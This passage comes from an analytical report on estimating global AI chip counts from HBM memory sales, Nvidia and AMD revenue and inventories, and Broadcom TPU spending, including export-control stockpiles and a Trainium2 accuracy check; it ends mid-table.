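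Still, an average price far below $15 per gigabyte seems unlikely. At $10, the four designers' HBM would have cost about $21 billion in 2025, or 60 percent of the market. Other buyers would have had to spend the remaining $14 billion in a year when US controls had largely closed off China. PC Gamer's *And I thought DDR5 prices were bad* reports that Samsung was asking about $700 for a stack of HBM4, the next generation, which was 20 to 30 percent more than for HBM3E. If an HBM3E stack held 36 GB, it cost $15 to $16 per gigabyte.

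### The stockpile of late 2024

In the fourth quarter of 2024, about 36 percent of the world's HBM, worth $2.65 billion, did not go to any of the four designers. Epoch AI attributes this to Chinese companies stockpiling memory before new US export controls took effect.

The controls introduced the first country-wide restrictions on selling advanced HBM to China, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*. The US government announced them on December 2 and required full compliance by December 31, but buyers had expected them for months. In August, Taipei Times (2024) reported that Huawei, Baidu and several start-ups had increased their purchases of Samsung's HBM since early that year. One of its sources said that China accounted for about 30 percent of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of the year.

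Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis report, estimate that Samsung sent 7 million stacks to China between the announcement and the deadline. To convert stacks into dollars, Epoch AI assumes that each held 16 GB, because Huawei's Ascend 910B has 64 GB in four stacks, and that the memory cost $12 to $15 per gigabyte:

7 million stacks × 16 GB = 112 million GB

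112 million GB × $12 to $15 = $1.34 billion to $1.68 billion

The stacks account for 51 to 63 percent of the residual, which leaves $1.0 billion to $1.3 billion unexplained. This result depends heavily on their capacity. If each stack had held 24 GB, together they would have been worth $2.0 billion to $2.5 billion, nearly the whole residual.

Chinese purchases in October and November could account for part of the gap. Patel and colleagues estimate that China obtained 11.4 million stacks directly from Samsung, and 13 million including other suppliers and routes. They don't say when the other 6 million arrived. At Epoch AI's stack size and prices, all 13 million would be worth $2.5 billion to $3.1 billion. The residual for 2024 was about $6.3 billion, so even if every stack arrived that year, at least half of it would need another explanation.

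The residual was also large before the December rush. The four designers took only 64 to 68 percent of the market throughout 2024, leaving about a third in every quarter. In the fourth quarter, it was mainly the residual's dollar value that changed, rising from between $1.6 billion and $1.8 billion to $2.65 billion. Earlier Chinese buying explains some of the steady third, but probably less than half. In the first half of the year, the market was worth $6 billion and the residual about $2 billion. Even if Samsung had supplied half the market, 30 percent of its revenue would have been only $0.9 billion.

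Like the CoWoS residual, the HBM residual can also include untracked designers' demand and estimation errors. Epoch AI says it can include stock held by manufacturing partners too. TSMC probably did not make many uncounted chips, at least in the fourth quarter, because the four designers were using 98 percent of its CoWoS capacity. Any memory that TSMC could not package must have gone into storage or to another packaging company, unless Epoch AI overestimated the market or underestimated what the four designers used.

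The following quarter best supports the stockpiling explanation. The residual fell to 15 percent, or about $940 million, once the controls were in force. The world market shrank by $1 billion even though the four designers bought roughly $700 million more. A constant error in prices or market shares would not have caused such a sudden drop, although errors in the timing of purchases could have contributed.

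### Memory bought ahead

Memory makers count a stack as sold even if it is sitting in a warehouse and isn't yet part of a chip. The Chinese stockpile is the extreme case, with enough memory for about 1.6 million Ascend 910C chips, SemiAnalysis estimates. US designers also buy ahead. Nvidia held $3.8 billion of raw materials in January 2026. Epoch AI assumes that 70 to 80 percent of Nvidia's inventory relates to GPUs, and that HBM makes up 30 to 70 percent of the GPU-related raw materials. This gives $0.8 billion to $2.1 billion of HBM, enough for between 175,000 and 470,000 B300s at $15 per gigabyte. An investigator who divided memory sales by memory per chip would count these B300s before they were made, and would count too few chips when Nvidia later used up the stock.

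Inventory is harder to correct for at Google and Amazon, because their manufacturing partners hold it and it doesn't appear in the two companies' accounts. Epoch AI does not model this inventory, and thinks leaving it out probably makes its estimate of the two companies' HBM use too low.

### Prices in 2026 and 2027

HBM suppliers usually set prices in annual contracts, so HBM prices did not follow the steep rise in ordinary DRAM prices that began in late 2025. ICT Business' *AI Demand Reshapes DRAM Rankings in 2Q26* (2026) reports that the average HBM price in the second quarter of 2026 was lower than a year earlier, mostly because HBM3E had become cheaper. Yet TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix’s HBM4 Push Puts HBM, General Memory Pricing* (2026) cites a Fubon Research estimate of $17 to $18 per gigabyte for HBM3E, which is above Epoch AI's range for the year before. SK Hynix denied selling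 HBM3E especially cheaply but would not disclose its contract terms.

HBM4 makes the average price per gigabyte less reliable for estimating chip counts. Fubon expects Nvidia to pay $31 to $32 per gigabyte for it. At the midpoint, $1 billion buys enough HBM4 for about 105,000 working chips with 288 GB each, less than half as many as $1 billion of HBM3E at $15 per gigabyte. Samsung expects HBM4 to make up more than 60 percent of its HBM sales in the second half of 2026, so converting its HBM revenue into a chip count requires knowing how much came from each generation.

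HBM prices may rise further in 2027. TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s Reported 15% Server Hike Boosts Samsung, SK hynix* (2026) cites a UBS forecast that the average price will rise 79 percent. The Tribune reports that TrendForce itself forecasts a 121 percent increase. If TrendForce is right, revenue would more than double even if the amount of memory sold stayed the same, and an investigator still using 2026 prices would count 2.2 times as many chips as the memory could supply.

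### New Chinese suppliers

Counting the output of three companies will work less well once China makes its own HBM in volume. No Chinese company does so yet, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026). ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), the country's largest DRAM maker, has sent samples of HBM3E to several Chinese chip designers and plans limited production by the end of 2026. *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026) reports yields of only 20 to 30 percent, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix according to Tom's Hardware.

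In 2025 Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026. If each held 16 GB, they would total 32 million gigabytes, or 1.4 percent of the memory that the world's $35 billion of HBM spending in 2025 would have bought at $15 per gigabyte. Leaving out CXMT's output would barely change a world total, but it would greatly change a count of China's chips. Such a count is already difficult because Huawei launched a card in March 2026 with 112 GB of HBM that it designed itself, and it has not said who makes the memory.

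### Chips that use no HBM

Even a perfect count of HBM would miss some AI chips, including the Groq, Cerebras and Nvidia L40S chips that also bypass CoWoS. It would miss Meta's first two generations of MTIA too, because they use a low-power memory called LPDDR5. The L40S uses graphics memory. Makers sell so much of both types of memory for phones and PCs that an investigator could learn little about AI chips from their totals, and would have to rely on the foundries' records of logic dies.

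Designers who can't get HBM have a reason to try other memory, particularly for chips that only run models. Tom's Hardware cites a chip from the Chinese company Axera that uses LPDDR5X. Huawei's Ascend chips still need HBM for training. Patel and colleagues consider the slower alternatives unsuitable for training leading language models with modern reinforcement learning, or for running them at large scale. HBM records should therefore cover the most powerful chips better than they cover small inference chips.

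### What shipment ledgers would add

Memory makers bill for what they ship, so their ledgers should list the number of stacks in each delivery, their generation and capacity, the customer, the date and the address. With the ledgers of all three makers, an auditor could count stacks directly, without needing prices or market shares.

The auditor would also need the packaging plant's records, to separate mounted memory from memory in storage:

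Stacks in working chips = stacks received − stacks scrapped − stacks still in storage

Suppose a plant received 8 million stacks for B300s, scrapped 400,000 and still had 800,000 in storage. The remaining 6.8 million, at eight per chip, would make 850,000 B300s. If the plant had reported only 700,000, the auditor would have 1.2 million stacks to ask about.

Samsung's ledger could also answer most of the questions about December 2024, including how many stacks went to China, how large they were and who bought them. It would be less useful for finding out who used them, since Samsung's Chinese customers, according to Patel and colleagues, passed the memory on to Huawei. Patel and colleagues also allege that after the controls began, CoAsia Electronics and Faraday supplied China with HBM packaged with non-functional chips, though they believe this trade has stopped. A memory maker's ledger could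 record the stacks in such packages as an ordinary sale to a customer outside China.

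## Counting Nvidia and AMD chips from sales and inventories

AI chips can also be counted from the chip designers' sales, which measure finished chips rather than the packaging and memory that went into them. Nvidia and AMD report revenue every quarter, and dividing it by an average price gives a rough number of chips. Epoch AI counts both companies' chips this way, and it can check its Nvidia count against totals the company has given for two generations of chips.

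### From revenue to chips

Nvidia divides the revenue of its Data Center business into Compute and Networking. Networking covers the switches and cables between chips, so it drops out of the calculation. Compute, usually 80 to 85 percent of the total, consists mostly of chips and servers but also includes some software and cloud services. These brought in about $2 billion in 2024, compared with about $100 billion for Compute as a whole, so Epoch AI assumes that 95 to 99 percent of Compute revenue comes from hardware. It divides this revenue among chip models, mostly using what Nvidia's executives say on earnings calls, and then applies a price to each model:

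Chips of one model = compute revenue × hardware share × model's share of hardware revenue ÷ average price

The quarter that ended in October 2025 makes a good example because Nvidia gave a fairly full breakdown of its revenue. Its data center revenue was $51 billion, including $8.2 billion from networking. According to *NVIDIA Corporation Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call*, Hopper chips brought in about $2 billion, and systems with the B300 accounted for two-thirds of Blackwell revenue. The calculation below assumes that 3 percent of Compute revenue came from software and cloud services, and that the rest, apart from Hopper, came from Blackwell. It uses the midpoints of Epoch AI's price ranges.

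| Item | Revenue | Price per chip | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | $42.8 billion | | |
| Hardware, at 97 percent | $41.5 billion | | |
| Hopper | $2.0 billion | $25,600 | 78,000 |
| B300 | $26.3 billion | $43,200 | 610,000 |
| B200 | $13.2 billion | $37,200 | 350,000 |

Nvidia would therefore have sold about 1.04 million chips in the quarter, 960,000 of them Blackwells. The Blackwell count would be 1.09 million if both Blackwell prices were at the bottom of their ranges, and 850,000 if both were at the top.

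Mistakes about how revenue splits between the B200 and the B300 hardly change the count, because the two prices are close. If the B300 had brought in 60 percent of Blackwell revenue instead of two-thirds, the total would rise by about 10,000 chips. The split matters much more for the H20, a weaker Hopper chip that Nvidia made for China. At 2024 prices, $1 billion of revenue came from selling about 82,000 H20s or 35,000 H100s.

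### Where the prices come from

Nvidia negotiates prices with its customers and does not publish them, so Epoch AI relies mostly on press reports and analysts' estimates.

| Chip | Year of sale | Price range |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2022–2023 | $10,000–15,000 |
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 2023 | $27,000–35,000 |
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 2024 | $25,000–32,000 |
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 2025 | $22,000–30,000 |
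| Nvidia H20 | 2024 | $10,000–15,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2024–2025 | $33,000–42,000 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | $38,000–49,000 |
| AMD MI300X | 2024–2025 | $10,000–15,000 |
| AMD MI355X | 2025 | $25,000–30,000 |

Nvidia sells some of its chips inside complete servers, so its Compute revenue also includes money for the other parts. In one cost breakdown, a server with eight H100s sold for about 38 percent more than the chips alone. But other companies assembled most H100 servers, so Epoch AI estimates that parts other than GPUs brought in less than 10 percent of Nvidia's data-center revenue. It makes the price ranges wide enough to cover this amount instead of subtracting it.

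Estimating the B200's price takes considerable judgment. SemiAnalysis estimates that a rack of 72 costs $3.2 million to $3.5 million, or $44,000 to $49,000 per chip. Part of that goes to Nvidia's networking business, which earned 18 percent of data-center revenue at the time. Subtracting the full 18 percent leaves $36,000 to $40,000. Other companies also supply some of the racks, and Nvidia earns nothing on the parts of those racks it doesn't make. Epoch AI widened the range to $33,000 to $42,000, a step it calls "somewhat unprincipled." For the B300, it adds 10 to 20 percent, largely because of the extra memory.

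Epoch AI then runs the same kind of random simulation as it does for packaging. It models prices with a log-normal distribution, which treats errors as proportional, so the midpoint of a price range is its geometric mean. For the B300, that is √(38,000 × 49,000), or about $43,200. The simulation gives a narrower range than setting every input to its extreme, because independent errors partly cancel. Errors with a common cause would not cancel. For example, if the largest customers all received an unreported discount, the count would be too low in every quarter.

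### Nvidia's own totals

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, gave a total of 6 million Blackwell dies (3 million chips) and said the company had sold 4 million Hopper chips for $100 billion. Both totals run through October 2025 and exclude China. Epoch AI's model comes fairly close to both.

| Generation | Nvidia | Epoch AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4.0 million | 4.3 million | +7.5 percent |
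| Blackwell | 3.0 million | 2.54 million | −15 percent |
| Both | 7.0 million | 6.84 million | −2 percent |

Revenue can show when a count of dies has been mistaken for a count of chips. At Epoch AI's central prices, its estimate of 2.54 million Blackwells implies about $100 billion in revenue. If 6 million chips had brought in that much, they would have sold for less than $17,000 each on average, about half the lowest price in Epoch's range for the B200. The same ambiguity affects Nvidia's statement on its November 2025 earnings call that customers had announced projects with about 5 million GPUs in total. If Nvidia was counting dies again, that means about 2.5 million chips. The figure also covers planned projects rather than deliveries.

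The Hopper count's agreement with Nvidia's own figure cannot independently confirm the method, because Epoch AI chose its price assumptions partly in light of that figure. Its January 2026 changelog reports a bug that had made the model use higher Nvidia prices for 2024 and 2025 than intended. Fixing the bug lowered the prices and raised the number of chips, apparently pushing the Hopper count above Nvidia's figure. Epoch AI then raised its price assumptions slightly, which left cumulative Hopper sales almost unchanged. It also had other reasons to raise them, including the revenue from servers.

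Huang's round numbers don't establish the average price of a Hopper chip either. They imply $25,000, but Epoch AI estimates Hopper revenue at about $126 billion, which at that price would mean 5 million chips, too many to round down to Huang's 4 million. At $30,000 each, it would mean 4.2 million. Some of the $126 billion may have come from other products. For example, Epoch AI assigns no revenue to the L40, a less powerful data-center GPU from the same period, so any L40 revenue is counted as Hopper revenue. One analyst expected L40 sales of $2 billion to $3 billion in 2023, which the model would count as 65,000 to 98,000 H100s instead of as L40s.

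Epoch AI describes no similar adjustment to its Blackwell prices, so the 15 percent shortfall is probably a better guide to the method's accuracy. The model may assign too much revenue to Hopper and too little to Blackwell, but moving the revenue from the extra 300,000 Hopper chips would add only about 220,000 Blackwells, roughly half of what is missing. The model's Blackwell prices may also be too high. To get 3 million chips from the same revenue, the average Blackwell would have had to sell for about $33,000, which is the bottom of the price range for the B200 and well below the range for the B300. Sales of standalone chips, which are cheaper than the versions Nvidia puts in racks, would also bring the average down.

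### New products and new prices in 2026

NVIDIA's data center revenue was $107.6 billion in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, more than double that of a year earlier. At this scale, a small mistake in the method causes a large error in the chip count. Misjudging networking's share of revenue by five percentage points, for example, would create an error of $5.4 billion, or about 125,000 B300s.

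The product mix is also changing. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that the Rubin generation brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production shipments. That figure covers the whole platform, including Vera CPUs as well as Rubin chips. For illustration, $20 billion would mean 400,000 chips at $50,000 of revenue per Rubin chip, or 286,000 at $70,000. Nvidia also sells Vera CPUs on their own and expects its CPU revenue to more than double in the fiscal year that begins in early 2027. CPUs count as Compute, so an investigator who assumed that all Compute revenue came from AI chips would overestimate the number of chips.

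Prices will change too. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia has been absorbing higher component costs to honor existing orders and plans new prices for the coming fiscal year. If Nvidia raised prices by 10 percent and the investigator missed the increase, the chip count would be 10 percent too high.

A large order for a cheaper product could cause a bigger error in the other direction. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* cites a Reuters report that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a combined sticker price above $35 billion, or roughly $12,000 per card. If Nvidia delivered all of them and reported the money as data-center revenue, dividing that revenue by the price of a B300 would give about 810,000 chips. Whoever runs the register would first have to decide whether these cards count as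 industrial AI chips.

### Chips that Nvidia made but did not sell

The revenue method only counts chips that somebody has bought. For a starting inventory, the vendor's finished stock has to be added:

Chips in existence = chips sold + finished chips still held by the vendor

Epoch AI uses Nvidia's balance sheet to estimate this stock. In January 2026 Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory, made up of $8.8 billion of unfinished products, $8.8 billion of finished ones, and raw materials. Accountants value inventory at what it cost to make, so dividing that value by a chip's production cost gives a chip count. A B200 costs about $6,400 to make. Adding $1,400 for the extra memory in a B300 brings its production cost to about $7,800.

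The finished goods probably included about $2.4 billion of H200s, which leaves $6.4 billion. Epoch AI assumes that 75 percent of the Blackwells in stock were B300s, so the average cost per chip would have been about $7,450. If GPUs made up three-quarters of the $6.4 billion, in line with their share of Nvidia's revenue, the company held about 640,000 finished Blackwells. If GPUs made up all of it, the company held about 860,000. Dividing the full $6.4 billion by a selling price of $42,000, instead of by cost, would give only 150,000.

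Unfinished products are harder to convert because some are bare logic dies while others already have their memory attached. Epoch AI estimates that about 70 percent of them had reached packaging, with a range of 55 to 82 percent. An investigator also has to avoid counting unfinished products twice, once as inventory in January and again as sales in the spring.

Epoch AI generally assumes that Nvidia sells its finished stock within about one quarter, because demand is so high. US export controls have produced two large exceptions. The first came in April 2025, when the US government began requiring a license to export the H20 to China. NVIDIA (2025) recorded a $4.5 billion charge for H20 "excess inventory and purchase obligations," which covered both goods it already had and supplies it had promised to buy. Epoch AI puts the inventory write-down at $1.9 billion and converts it into 600,000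 to 700,000 chips, which matches outside reports of how many were left unsold.

Nvidia's announcement gave a single figure for inventory and obligations together, so it can't confirm the $1.9 billion. Game Industry Library (2025), summarizing one of Nvidia's quarterly filings, gives inventory provisions of $3.6 billion for the nine months to October 2025, including $378 million in the last three months. That leaves about $3.2 billion for the first half of the fiscal year, which could include a write-down of $1.9 billion or a considerably larger one. Treating the whole $4.5 billion as finished chips would more than double the count, to between 1.4 million and 1.7 million.

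A later sale gives some support to the conversion from dollars to chips. In August 2025 NVIDIA (2025) reported that it had released $180 million of its H20 reserves in connection with about $650 million of unrestricted sales to customers outside China. At Epoch AI's central 2025 price of $11,400 per H20, those sales covered about 57,000 chips. If Nvidia had written these chips down to zero, they had cost about $3,160 each to make, which is within the range of $2,700 to $3,200 implied by Epoch AI's figures.

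The sale also shows that written-down chips aren't necessarily scrap. A write-down lowers their value in the accounts, but the company can still sell them. Nvidia later sold about $60 million of H20s, or roughly 5,000 chips, under new export licenses. If the original stock was 600,000 to 700,000, these two sales would leave more than half a million H20s to account for. Only Nvidia's stock records could show whether it still has them, sold them elsewhere or took them apart.

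### The stranded H200s

The second exception was the H200. Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock at the end of 2025, according to a Reuters report cited by Epoch AI, and probably meant to sell them to Chinese customers once the US government allowed it. A count based on sales would have left out both these and the H20s, roughly 1.3 million finished chips in total. That is almost a fifth of the 7 million that Huang said Nvidia had sold outside China.

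President Trump said in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) describes the conditions that followed in January. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and the government charged a 25 percent tariff when they entered the country for testing. Shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity shipped to US customers.

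H200 sales to China began slowly because the Chinese government was reluctant to let the chips in. etnet's *【ＡＩ】英偉達確認向華交付H200芯片，惟銷售收入佔數據中心業務不足1%* (2026) reports that they made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data-center revenue, or under $890 million, in the quarter ending in July 2026. Nvidia had also taken $400 million in charges for excess H200 stock over the previous six months. *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (Stan, 2026) reported that the company still forecast no data-center revenue from the country, but it sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products there in the following quarter, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. On November 17 Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, said that Nvidia had stopped shipping these products and had no current plans to resume.

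If Nvidia charged $22,000 to $30,000 per chip, as Epoch AI estimates for Hopper in 2025, the $2.4 billion would account for 80,000 to 109,000 chips. The previous quarter would add at most 40,000, for a total of up to about 150,000. This total is uncertain. Financial Express notes that the $2.4 billion may include other Hopper models and Nvidia may have charged Chinese customers a different price.

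In November 2026 CNA reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that about 600,000 more H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had not approved large-scale imports. Several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000. Even at $22,000 each, 600,000 chips would have cost $13.2 billion, four times the revenue Nvidia reported from licensed sales to China in the two quarters combined. So most of the chips in Hong Kong either still belonged to Nvidia or Nvidia had recorded them as sales to somebody else.

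The chips in Hong Kong may well be the same ones that Nvidia had in stock at the end of 2025. Subtracting up to 150,000 from 700,000 leaves at least 550,000, which is close to the number in Hong Kong. However, none of these reports identifies them as the same chips, and Nvidia could have made more H200s in 2026 or sold some of the old ones in other countries. An investigator who added the two reported stocks would count 1.3 million H200s when there might be little more than half as many. The US testing requirement could help settle the question, since the laboratories should know how many chips they received. Serial numbers would show whether any chip appeared in both stocks.

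### AMD

AMD's AI chips, the Instinct series, are harder to count from revenue because AMD reports their sales together with those of its EPYC server CPUs. Epoch AI relies mainly on AMD's disclosure that Instinct revenue exceeded $5 billion in 2024. AMD's whole data-center business had revenue of $12.6 billion that year. AMD also said that revenue from its MI300 chips passed $1 billion in the second quarter, which helps divide the annual total by quarter.

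If AMD had sold only MI300Xs in 2024, at $10,000 to $15,000 each, its $5 billion in Instinct revenue would correspond to 333,000 to 500,000 chips. It also sold other models, including about 44,500 MI300As for El Capitan, a US supercomputer, at an estimated $6,000 to $7,500 each. Instinct revenue was only about 5 percent of Nvidia's Compute revenue over roughly the same period, so even a large error in AMD's count would barely change the world total. But such an error could leave more than 100,000 chips out of a register that has to list every one.

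Epoch AI is less sure about 2025. Its documentation gives two different ranges for Instinct's share of data-center revenue in the third quarter, 35 to 50 percent and 40 to 53 percent. Together, they imply Instinct revenue of $1.5 billion to $2.3 billion. If all of it came from the MI355X, AMD sold between 51,000 and 92,000 chips, and more if some came from older, cheaper models.

AMD's inventory is even less informative because its finished goods, worth $2.5 billion at the end of March 2026, include CPUs and other products. Epoch AI assumes that Instinct chips made up 15 to 70 percent of that total, or $375 million to $1.75 billion at production cost. As Nvidia had done with the H20, AMD wrote down chips it had designed for China, taking an $800 million charge on the MI308X in the second quarter of 2025. By the end of the year it had obtained export licenses, sold some of the chips and reversed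 $360 million of the write-down.

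## Tracing Google TPUs, Amazon Trainium, Meta MTIA and other in-house chips

In-house chips are harder to count than Nvidia's but usually easier to trace to an owner. Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft design them mainly for their own data centers, so there is no public sale price for outsiders to use. But until 2026 each family had essentially one owner, which has to know where its chips are to run and repair them. Google has the most in-house chips, and Epoch AI estimates that its TPUs gave it more AI computing capacity than any other company at the end of 2025.

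The operator of a chip register could list most in-house chips by asking these four companies, but checking their answers would take more work. An auditor can check an Nvidia server sale by comparing Nvidia's records with the buyer's, but there may be no record outside Amazon when it moves a Trainium chip between its own buildings.

### Who else has records

Broadcom should have the fullest records for TPUs, because it orders them from TSMC and sells them to Google. It is also Meta's partner for MTIA. Amazon does more of the work itself through its subsidiary Annapurna Labs, which designs Trainium with help from the chip design firms Marvell and Alchip. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the guide to its chip sales database, these two firms reportedly earn much less from Trainium than Broadcom does from TPUs. Broadcom's revenue is therefore a useful public guide to the number of TPUs,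 but Marvell's and Alchip's revenue is less useful for estimating the number of Trainium chips. TSMC and the memory makers also have records, but only up to the packaging plant.

For TPUs, an auditor could compare the number of packages TSMC finished, chips Broadcom billed for and chips Google received. The three numbers should match after allowing for samples, rejects and chips in transit. For Trainium, the auditor would first have to find out whether Amazon, Marvell or Alchip had ordered each batch. If two of them reported the same wafers, adding their reports would count the chips twice.

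### From Broadcom's revenue to Google's spending

Without those records, outsiders can start from the AI revenue Broadcom reports every quarter. This revenue includes networking products and custom AI chips, which Broadcom calls XPUs. Its executives have said XPUs bring in roughly 65 to 70 percent of the total. Epoch AI then estimates how much of the XPU revenue came from Google.

| Step | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
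|---|---|---|
| Broadcom's AI chip revenue | $12.2 billion | $20 billion |
| Revenue from custom AI chips | $8.0–8.5 billion | $13 billion |
| Google's spending on TPUs | $7.0–7.5 billion | $12 billion |

A disclosure by Meta makes it fairly easy to work out Google's share of Broadcom's XPU revenue for 2024. Google and Meta were Broadcom's two main XPU customers. Because Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, sits on Meta's board, Meta disclosed that it had spent about $987 million with Broadcom. Subtracting that from Broadcom's XPU revenue leaves $7.0 billion to $7.5 billion for Google. If Meta spent some of the money on other products, Google's share was slightly higher.

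The 2025 figure depends on weaker evidence. Google's capital spending rose by about 75 percent that year. If its TPU spending grew as fast, it reached $12 billion to $13 billion. Estimates that attribute around 90 percent of Broadcom's XPU revenue to Google imply about $12 billion. Other analysts' estimates range from $11 billion to $13 billion.

Analysts also have to work out who Broadcom's other customers are. Counterpoint Research's *Custom XPUs Driving Broadcom's Growth Into 2026 and Beyond* names ByteDance as a likely third customer, alongside Google and Meta. Epoch AI's figures imply that Google paid an average of about $4,400 per TPU in 2025, so every $1 billion of Broadcom revenue wrongly attributed to Google would overstate the TPU count by about 230,000 chips.

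### From spending to chips

Google doesn't publish the price it pays for a TPU either. Epoch AI estimates what each generation costs Broadcom to produce, by adding up the logic dies, memory, packaging and other parts. It then allows for Broadcom's gross margin, the share of the price left over after production costs:

Price to Google = production cost ÷ (1 − Broadcom's gross margin)

Epoch AI's central estimate of the margin is 60 percent, with a range of 50 to 65 percent. It estimates that a TPU v7 costs $4,600 to $5,500 to make. If the cost is $5,000, Google would pay $12,500 per chip at a 60 percent margin, and $1 billion would buy 80,000 chips. The same amount would buy 100,000 chips at a 50 percent margin and 70,000 at 65 percent.

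Tan's public remarks about the margin have changed. In early 2024 he said custom chips could earn margins similar to Broadcom's overall margin, then about 75 percent. At that margin, $1 billion would buy just 50,000 of the same chips. In 2025 Broadcom said XPU margins were lower than its overall margin, and the bank UBS estimated them at 55 percent. In early 2026 Tan firmly rejected a suggestion that they were only 45 to 50 percent, and his answer implied 60 to 65 percent.

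Reported prices for the older TPUs agree well with Epoch AI's estimates. For the v7, Epoch AI's median is $12,000, which matches a report by The Information, and one analyst estimated $13,000. But a research firm put the v7 at $8,000, and its prices for three earlier generations were close to Epoch AI's. If that firm is right, Google's spending on the v7 bought 50 percent more chips than Epoch AI estimates.

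The count also depends on which generations Google bought, because they differ so much. The table uses Epoch AI's median prices and its conversion to H100-equivalents.

| TPU generation | Price to Google | Chips per $1 billion | H100-equivalents per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| v5e | $2,700 | 370,000 | 74,000 |
| v5p | $6,000 | 167,000 | 77,000 |
| v6e | $4,100 | 244,000 | 226,000 |
| v7 | $12,000 | 83,000 | 194,000 |

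Google's $12 billion in chip spending in 2025 would have bought either 1 million v7 chips or 2.9 million v6e chips. In Epoch AI's January 2026 model, Google bought mostly the v6e.

| Period of 2025 | v5e and v5p | v6e | v7 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 192,000 | 405,000 | – | 597,000 |
| April–June | 32,000 | 659,000 | – | 691,000 |
| July–September | – | 729,000 | 51,000 | 781,000 |
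| October 1–November 2 | – | 256,000 | 29,000 | 285,000 |

These add up to about 2.35 million chips. They cost less than $12 billion because Broadcom's fiscal year also includes the last two months of 2024. At the same average price, the full $12 billion would have bought about 2.7 million.

Epoch AI gives a 90 percent interval for each TPU generation in each quarter. For the third quarter of 2025, the interval is 563,000 to 921,000 for the v6e and 24,000 to 78,000 for the v7. The low ends of all the intervals add up to 1.7 million TPUs for the ten months, and the high ends add up to 3.1 million. As with Nvidia, the interval for the total should be narrower than that, although a wrong margin would shift every quarter's estimate in the same direction.

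Google says little about how many TPUs of each generation it buys, so Epoch AI relies on Google's announcements, which tend to come as production ramps up, and on conversations with experts. In January 2026 the experts persuaded it that factories switch from one TPU to the next much faster than it had assumed. In the revised model, the v6e starts later, in the third quarter of 2024, but grows quickly enough to be the dominant TPU by the first quarter of 2025. Epoch AI also lowered its estimate of Broadcom's margin. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, these revisions raised the number of TPUs by only about 5 percent but their combined capacity by 36 percent. A dollar buys fewer v6e chips than v5e chips, but about three times the capacity. An investigator could therefore count TPUs almost correctly and still badly misjudge their computing capacity.

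### TPU shipments in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 65 percent more than in the second. Shipments were close to those of the third quarter of 2025, but the 2026 chips had a combined capacity of 2 million H100-equivalents, about two and a half times that of the chips shipped a year earlier.

The average chip equaled 2.5 H100s, slightly more than a v7, so the total probably included some newer models. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom had begun production shipments of the TPU 8i, which Tan claims is at least comparable to Nvidia's Rubin GPU.

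The 2025 method still gives a plausible answer when applied to 2026 revenue. Broadcom's AI chip revenue was $16.7 billion in the fiscal quarter ending in July, according to TIKR's *Google, Anthropic, and OpenAI Just Locked In Broadcom's Q3 Earnings Through 2028*. The company forecast $21.7 billion for the following quarter, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*. Taking July from the first fiscal quarter and August and September from the second gives about $20 billion for the calendar quarter. If XPUs made up 65 percent of that, and Google 78 percent of XPU revenue, as HSBC forecast for 2026, Google spent about $10.2 billion. At $12,000 per chip, this would be around 850,000 TPUs.

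This is only 6 percent above Epoch AI's figure, but the agreement is weak evidence because Epoch AI has also based its TPU counts on Broadcom's revenue, and the calculation here uses a revenue forecast and a 2025 price. If the new models had raised the average price to $15,000, the same spending would have bought about 680,000 chips.

### The Trainium2 test

Trainium2 is the best available test of how well outsiders can estimate the number of in-house chips. In early January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had received 2.5 million Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025, and noted in its published data that it was "relatively confident" the total was above 2 million. On February 5, Amazon announced that Trainium2 was "fully subscribed with 1.4 million chips landed." Epoch AI's estimate was too high by a factor of about 1.8, and Epoch AI adopted Amazon's number in March.

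The estimate relied heavily on Project Rainier, a group of data centers that Amazon built for Anthropic. Epoch AI used satellite data and company statements to estimate that, at the end of 2025, 714,000 Trainium2 chips were running at the project's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, and 320,000 at its campus in Madison, Mississippi. Amazon had said that New Carlisle had nearly 500,000 by October and that the company planned to have 1 million there by the end of the year.

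Getting from two campuses to Amazon's whole stock takes two more numbers:

All Trainium2 chips = chips at the two campuses ÷ (campuses' share of Anthropic's chips × Anthropic's share of all chips)

Epoch AI estimated that 70 to 85 percent of the Trainium2 chips Anthropic used were at the two campuses. SemiAnalysis had estimated that Anthropic's Trainium capacity in early 2025, most of which predated the campuses, was 15 percent of its capacity at the end of the year. Epoch AI guessed more roughly that Anthropic used 60 to 90 percent of all Trainium2 chips. SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic was the only large outside user and needed much more capacity than Amazon's own services did, but didn't give Anthropic's exact share.

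The table keeps the number of chips at the campuses fixed at 1.03 million and changes only the two shares.

| Campuses' share of Anthropic's chips | Anthropic's share of all chips | All Trainium2 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 85 percent | 90 percent | 1.35 million |
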